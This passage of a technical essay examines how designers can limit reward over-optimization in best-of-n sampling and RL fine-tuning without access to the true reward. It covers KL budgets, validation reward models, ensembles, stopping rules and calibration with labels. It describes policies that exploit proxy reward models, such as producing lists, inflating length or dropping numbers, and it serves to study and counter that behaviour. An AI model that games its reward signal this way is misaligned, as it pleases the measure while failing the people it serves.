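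Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is a standard Gaussian and the proxy is exact except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it adds Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. Extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre outputs, so the true reward can't rise without limit. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.) Kwa and colleagues think this general kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall.

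To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked approximately Gaussian, as did a smaller reward model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Returning the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and the KL divergence by 13.35 nats, because the chat model would almost never write that sequence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out exploits that need less KL divergence. A designer can check the scores of ordinary samples offline, because this doesn't require the true reward. However, a light tail in the scores is only indirect evidence of a light tail in the errors.

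## Setting n, steps or β without the true reward

Designers who have only fixed data can control how far a policy moves from the reference, but they cannot tell from the data how far it should move, because the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall.

### Keeping to a KL budget

Suppose the designers allow a KL divergence of at most 3 nats. With best-of-n, they can choose n = 53 before drawing a sample, since the formula gives 2.99 nats for 53 and 3.01 for 54. If they instead set β or the number of training steps, they have to train first, then sample outputs from the trained policy and average the log-ratio of its probabilities to the reference policy's. If the result is too high, they go back to an earlier checkpoint or raise β. None of this requires the true reward, but in a control task it does require a model of the environment, because the divergence over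 whole trajectories depends on which states the new policy visits.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used KL budgets in this way in *WebGPT*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models to answer questions with a text-based web browser, then trained them further with PPO and a small KL penalty. They decided when to stop based on the reward model's score at a given KL budget. The runs ended at 10.5 nats for the model with 760 million parameters, 6.8 for 13 billion and about 12 for 175 billion. Early stopping reduced how much they had to tune the penalty coefficient. But they chose the largest model's budget by asking people to compare answers, and used those results to guide the other two. An offline designer can enforce a budget just as easily but can't use such comparisons to choose it.

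### The cost of comparing settings

Nakano and colleagues also show how to evaluate many values of n with one set of samples. For each question they draw N answers and sort them by proxy score. If we pick n of the N answers at random, the one at rank i (counting from the worst) is the best of the n with probability

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each answer's score by this probability gives an unbiased estimate of the average score under best-of-n, for every n up to N. With four answers, the weights for n = 2 are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from worst to best. The score can be the proxy reward, a second model's score or a human rating, as long as every answer in the pool has one.

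The estimates are less precise when n is close to N. At n = N, only the top answer to each question counts, so a precise estimate requires many questions.

| Parameter | When the designers know the KL divergence | Cost of comparing ten settings |
|---|---|---|
| n | Upper bound known before sampling | One pool of reference samples |
| Steps | After sampling from each checkpoint | One training run and samples from ten checkpoints |
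| β | After training | Ten training runs and samples from ten policies |

A single training run takes less compute than ten, but its checkpoints may understate the reward achievable at a given KL divergence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a policy in the middle of training may be under-optimized, so longer training with a suitable penalty could find a higher reward at the same divergence. They therefore trained a separate policy to near convergence for each penalty coefficient.

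Designers can preview the effect of β without training by reweighting reference samples, as Aouad and colleagues did. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way, Best-of-Poisson, which sets n to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If the reward is the quantile u, the KL divergence of this policy is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's at the same expected reward. Since Best-of-Poisson is a mixture of best-of-n policies, designers can evaluate it with the same pool of samples. Both previews describe the exact tilted policy, though, and training may produce a different one.

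### Two worlds with the same data

A cheap search is useful only if the designers have a score that shows which setting is best, and fixed data may not contain one. Take a task where the true reward equals the proxy's quantile u for the bottom 99% of outcomes. In a good world, the top 1% are excellent and have a true reward of 2. In a bad world, they are exploits with a true reward of −2. The expected true reward of best-of-n is

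n/(n+1) · 0.99^(n+1) ± 2 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

with a plus sign in the good world and a minus sign in the bad one.

| n | Chance of landing in the top 1% | True reward, good world | True reward, bad world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.91 |

In the good world n should be as large as possible, and in the bad world it should be 5. Suppose none of the recorded outcomes come from the top 1%, which is quite likely for a small dataset. For example, 50 random outcomes from the reference policy have a 61% chance of all missing the top 1%. The data are then equally probable in both worlds, and the proxy reward is the same, so any rule that uses only the data and the proxy reward chooses the same n in both.

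If n can be at most 100, every such rule falls short of the best true reward by at least 0.34 in at least one of the two worlds. The best true rewards in the two worlds, 1.63 and 0.69, add up to 2.31 before rounding. For any single n, the ± terms cancel, and the two rewards add up to 2·n/(n+1)·0.99^(n+1), which is at most 1.63. The two shortfalls therefore total at least 0.69, so at least one of them is half that or more. Choosing n at random doesn't help, because the sum is then an average of the sums for each n. Rules for setting β or the number of steps face the same problem, since they also have to choose the same policy in both worlds.

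Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Whether or Where?*. If two possible true rewards differ only in the top fraction δ of the proxy's ranking, their values under best-of-n differ by at most the range of the rewards times 1 − (1−δ)ⁿ, which is less than nδ for n above 1. The unknown outcomes therefore matter little while n is well below 1/δ. In the example, best-of-2 limits the difference between the worlds to 0.08 but gives up most of the possible gain in the good world.

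Demonstrations can provide some evidence about whether the top 1% is good or bad. If skilled demonstrators never chose it, it is probably bad, unless they didn't know about it, in which case its absence from the data isn't evidence about its quality. To decide whether it is good, designers need either new information or an assumption, such as one about what the demonstrators knew.

### A second reward model

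A common approach is to train two reward models on separate sets of comparisons, optimize the policy against the first, and use the second to choose n, the number of steps or β. This assumes the second model won't share the first one's mistakes. Nakano and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter validation model on a separate split of their data, and its scores predicted human preferences well for best-of-n up to n = 64. They expect it to overestimate human preference for large enough n, because the answers will eventually exploit errors that both models make. They endorse its use only for policies that have not been optimized with reinforcement learning.

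If the validation model shares errors with the proxy, its score also overstates the gain in true reward. Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1, and each model's score adds an error of its own and an error common to both, all independent and Gaussian with a variance of 0.5. Selection that raises the proxy score by 2 then raises the validation score by 1.5 and the true reward by 1, so the validation model removes only half of the overstatement. If the common error also makes the true reward fall, the validation score will peak too late or not at all.

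Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two models with different pretraining ranked different answers first in best-of-16 more than half the time. A model's top-ranked answers also got higher scores from other models with the same pretraining than from models with different pretraining. A validation model built on the same pretrained model as the proxy will therefore score the proxy's choices too highly, even if it was trained on separate comparisons.

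Training the validation model on separate comparisons also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data. Policies trained with reinforcement learning looked more over-optimized when judged by PaLM 2 than by the larger reward model. The best validation model would therefore differ from the first model in both pretraining and comparison data, but it could still learn mistakes that all the human labellers make. In the two-world example, its training data would contain no more evidence about the top 1% than the first model's.

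### Disagreement within an ensemble

Designers can also train several reward models and stop optimizing when the models begin to disagree about the policy's outputs. This assumes that the models disagree where they are wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found that agreement on the ranking of summaries fell during reinforcement learning, especially with weak KL penalties and between models with different pretraining. Ensembles of separately pretrained models also gave better rewards to optimize. On a summarization task with 3-billion-parameter reward models, best-of-n beat the starting policy 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble from a single pretraining run, and 85.3% with one model.

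However, the models also agreed on several exploits. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Optimizing summaries for quality doubled their length, while optimizing them for factual accuracy made them shorter and left out numbers. The individual models and the ensemble all encouraged these changes, so a limit on disagreement would probably not have stopped them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data.

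High disagreement is therefore a good reason to stop, but its absence is weak evidence that continuing is safe. The designers also have to choose the disagreement threshold without the true reward.

### Ranking policies from recorded data

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tried to rank trained policies without running them, using action values learned from recorded data. The quality of the ranking depended on the learning algorithm and on how they estimated the values. When they chose both carefully, they could rank policies reliably and pick one close to the best.

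The estimates also have settings that must be chosen. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation and propose a method without such settings. It worked on tasks with discrete actions, such as Atari games, but for continuous actions they had to combine it with ordinary value estimates. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most papers on offline learning avoid the problem and report results for the best settings.

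These methods estimate how well a new policy would perform without running it, but they still need the true reward, which the recorded data usually include for each action. If the rewards come from a learned model instead, the methods estimate the policy's proxy return, and a policy that exploits the proxy will rank highly.

Held-out demonstrations seem to offer a way round this. For the tilted policy with s = 1/β, their average log-probability is

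E_demo[log π_ref(y)] + s · E_demo[r(y)] − log Z(s)

The slope of the log-probability in s is the demonstrators' average proxy reward minus the policy's, so the log-probability is highest where the two rewards are equal. A reference policy that imitates the demonstrators well already earns about the same proxy reward as they do, so the best value is near s = 0, which means no optimization. If the reference policy earns less proxy reward than the demonstrators, the method allows some optimization, but only until the policy's reward matches theirs. In effect, the method assumes that a policy should not be optimized to outperform the demonstrators.

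*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) uses a similar comparison to choose among trained agents when their true reward is unavailable. It divides the agent's learned reward by the expert's. This assumes that errors in the learned reward inflate both values by the same proportion and so cancel out, which is reasonable while the agent behaves like the expert. The errors don't cancel in the case that matters most here, when the agent exploits the learned reward, because the exploit inflates only the agent's value.

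*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that policy training has no equivalent of a validation dataset. Its method lets the user adjust how close the policy stays to the original while the policy is running. The user has to try the policy out to judge how well each setting works.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from a bound on the proxy's error. The paper represents a policy as a vector of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The policy's expected return is the dot product of this vector with the vector of rewards. The paper compares two reward functions by the angle between them, after removing components that contribute the same return under every policy. An angle of zero means that the two functions rank all policies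 identically.

The designers have to supply an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Let φ be the angle between the latest change in the policy and the proxy reward. The true reward could be up to θ further away, at an angle of φ + θ from the change. If that exceeds 90 degrees, the change might lower the true reward. This happens when cos φ is less than sin θ, so the rule is to stop when

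(rise in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector. With θ = 30°, training stops when the proxy reward is rising at less than half the fastest possible rate per unit of distance. If this rate only falls during training, the rule picks the policy in the run with the best worst-case true reward. (The pseudocode in the paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

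Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated environments such as grid worlds, with 30,400 combinations of settings. Without the rule, over-optimization occurred in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented all of them but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any reward function within the angle θ could fall, even if most of the others would still be rising.

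The three-answer example from the first section shows how cautious this rule can be. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. Once the averages are subtracted, the angle between them is exactly 90 degrees. A valid θ must then be at least 90 degrees, so the rule stops before the first step. But a KL penalty with β = 1.24 would have raised the true reward from 0.40 to 0.47.

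If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the reward-learning method and the amount of data, or from an expensive measurement of the true reward, such as expert judgement. The first approach relies on an assumption about worlds that the data can't distinguish, and the second requires new information.

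### Calibration with true labels

If people can judge a sample of outputs, the designers can estimate the best n directly. HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy rewards to quantiles and looks for the n at which the expected true reward stops rising:

∫₀¹ r*(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

where r*(u) is the true reward at quantile u. The same method can set the temperature of soft best-of-n.

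One test of HedgeTune reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. Soft best-of-n, with its temperature set by HedgeTune, earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, HedgeTune used gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, or about ten million labels. It found the peak when there was one, but this doesn't show how well it would work with the few hundred labels people might provide.

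At large n, labels on reference samples are of little use for evaluating best-of-n, because few of those samples resemble the ones it selects. Labelling the selected outputs is more efficient, but with 100 labels, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too imprecise to choose between neighbouring values of n.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that the curve of expected true reward against n has no more turning points than the true reward has when plotted against the quantile. Stopping at the first decline is therefore optimal if the true reward has a single peak across quantiles, but otherwise it may not be. Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the curve has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward, which can't be right in general. If the true reward is 1 for quantiles from 0.5 to 0.99 and above 0.9999, and 0 everywhere else, the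 expected true reward of best-of-n is 0.93 at n = 6, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.63 at n = 10,000.

Their own method uses labels to decide whether to limit n. They tested it on public data with 32 responses per prompt, scored by 13 reward models on five tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. On half of the data for each task, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average accuracy of all 32. If the top four were less accurate, they limited n to the value that worked best on that half; otherwise they left it at 32. They then measured the effect on the other half.

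The top responses were worse than average in six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all in code generation. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on this task peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at n = 32. The limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points in those six combinations and by 0.9 points over all 65. A rank-based version of soft best-of-n did about as well, with gains of 9.2 and 0.7 points.

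These results suggest that a large n, at least up to 32, is often safe for tasks like these. They don't justify a larger n, because any pool of samples can miss a decline that starts at an n larger than the pool. For this reason, Gui, Shao and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve.

### Signals from the proxy alone

Two other signals need neither labels nor a second model. The first is the shape of the proxy's score distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues describe Best-of-Tails, a 2026 method by Hsu and colleagues that estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and uses that estimate to decide how cautiously to select. The method assumes that the tail of the scores reflects the tail of the errors, which may be false because excellent answers can also produce a heavy tail.

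Gui, Shao and colleagues could not compare their method directly with Best-of-Tails, but they tested a simpler signal, the spread of the highest scores. They measured how well it identified cases where limiting n would help, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The spread scored 0.355, which is worse than chance. The accuracy of the top responses scored 0.983, and the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones scored 0.972, but both require labels.

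The second signal is the size of the gradient of the expected proxy reward. Ackermann and colleagues penalize large gradients during training because a sharp peak in the proxy is more likely to be an error. A small gradient doesn't reliably identify a good checkpoint, though, because it can also mean that the policy has already settled on an exploit. In the three-answer example, the length of the gradient with respect to the logits is 0.37 at the reference policy and again at β = 1.24, where the true reward peaks. At β = 0.25 it is only 0.09, and the true reward has fallen to 0.07. A rule that picked the smallest gradient would choose the worst of these policies. Comparing gradients only between policies with the same proxy reward would avoid this mistake, but it would still assume that errors are sharp.

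### Carrying a setting from n to training

Searching for the best n takes much less compute than searching over steps or β, so designers may want to find the best n first and then train a policy to the same strength. However, neither KL divergence nor average proxy score is a reliable way to match the two.

The best n is 5 in the bad world of the two-world example. We assume that the proxy scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and that training reaches the exact tilted policy.

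| Policy | KL (nats) | Average proxy score | Chance of landing in the top 1% | True reward, bad world | True reward, good world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 4.9% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Tilted, same KL | 0.81 | 1.27 | 14.6% | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Tilted, same proxy score | 0.68 | 1.16 | 12.2% | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Tilted, best β for the bad world | 0.17 | 0.58 | 4.0% | 0.54 | 0.70 |

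The tilted policies matched to best-of-5 on KL divergence or average score both do worse than the reference policy in the bad world, even though the designers chose the right n. Both move much more probability to the extreme top of the ranking than best-of-5 does. The right KL divergence for the tilted policy is about a fifth of that for best-of-5.

With real optimizers, matching KL can instead stop training too early, because much of PPO's divergence comes from changes that hardly affect the reward. For the largest WebGPT model, people preferred best-of-64 to the starting policy 68% of the time, at a divergence of at most 3.17 nats. They preferred the reinforcement-learning policy to the starting policy only 58% of the time, even though its divergence was about 12 nats. Stopping that run at 3.17 nats would probably have given up much of its smaller gain.

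Matching by proxy score avoids this problem, because divergence that doesn't raise the score no longer counts. Stiennon and colleagues offer some support for it, since their labellers rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally at the same average score. It misleads when two policies reach the same average in different ways, such as one with many moderately better outputs and the other with a few extreme ones. It can also mislead when designers carry a setting from one PPO run to another. In the penalty sweep by Gao and colleagues, a penalized run reached the unpenalized run's best proxy score at a lower KL divergence, so stopping there would have been too early and matching by KL would have been better.

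Designers can start from a matched setting if they then check the trained policy with the signal they used to choose n. But that signal may not transfer to the trained policy either, as the WebGPT validation model illustrates. The most direct way to keep a tuned n is to train the policy to imitate best-of-n, as Sessa and colleagues do, which avoids converting n into another parameter.

### Favouring typical outputs

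Instead of lowering n, designers can change how they choose among the n samples. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) proposes MBR-BoN, which adds a bonus for similarity to the other samples. It returns the output with the highest value of

r(y) + w · (average similarity of y to the n samples)

where w ≥ 0 sets the size of the bonus. The second term comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method that ignores the reward and returns the most central sample. It favours the kind of output that the reference policy often produces, so an unusual output needs a higher proxy reward to win.

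For example, if an exploit has an average similarity of 0.2 and the best ordinary answer has 0.6, the exploit is selected only if its proxy reward is more than 0.4w higher. If its proxy reward is higher by 1, any w above 2.5 excludes it. The bonus doesn't help with an exploit that the reference policy already produces often, because many of the other samples will resemble it. The choice of similarity measure also matters, since two texts can share most of their words but differ in the one that makes an answer wrong.

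Increasing β brings the policy back to the reference, but increasing w moves it toward always returning the most typical of the n samples. That policy can be as far from the reference in KL divergence as ordinary best-of-n. For any w, no output becomes more than n times as likely as under the reference, so the divergence can't exceed log n.

MBR-BoN lets designers use a large n with less risk from unusual outputs, but they also have to set w. In the two-world example, if the top 1% are unlike the other outcomes, w should be large in the bad world and zero in the good one, but the data don't show which world is real.
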